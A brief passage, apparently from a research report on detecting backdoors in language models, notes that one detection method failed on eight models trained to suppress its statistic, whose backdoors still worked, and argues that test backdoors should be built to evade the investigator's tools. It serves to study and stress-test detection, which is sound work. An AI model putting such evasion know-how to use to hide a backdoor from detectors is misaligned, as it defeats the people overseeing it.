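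The rates also apply only to attackers who haven't prepared for these tools. For example, Khilar's method failed on all eight models he trained to suppress its statistic, and their backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt. If the attacker could have known which tools the investigator would use, some of the planted backdoors should be designed to evade those tools.
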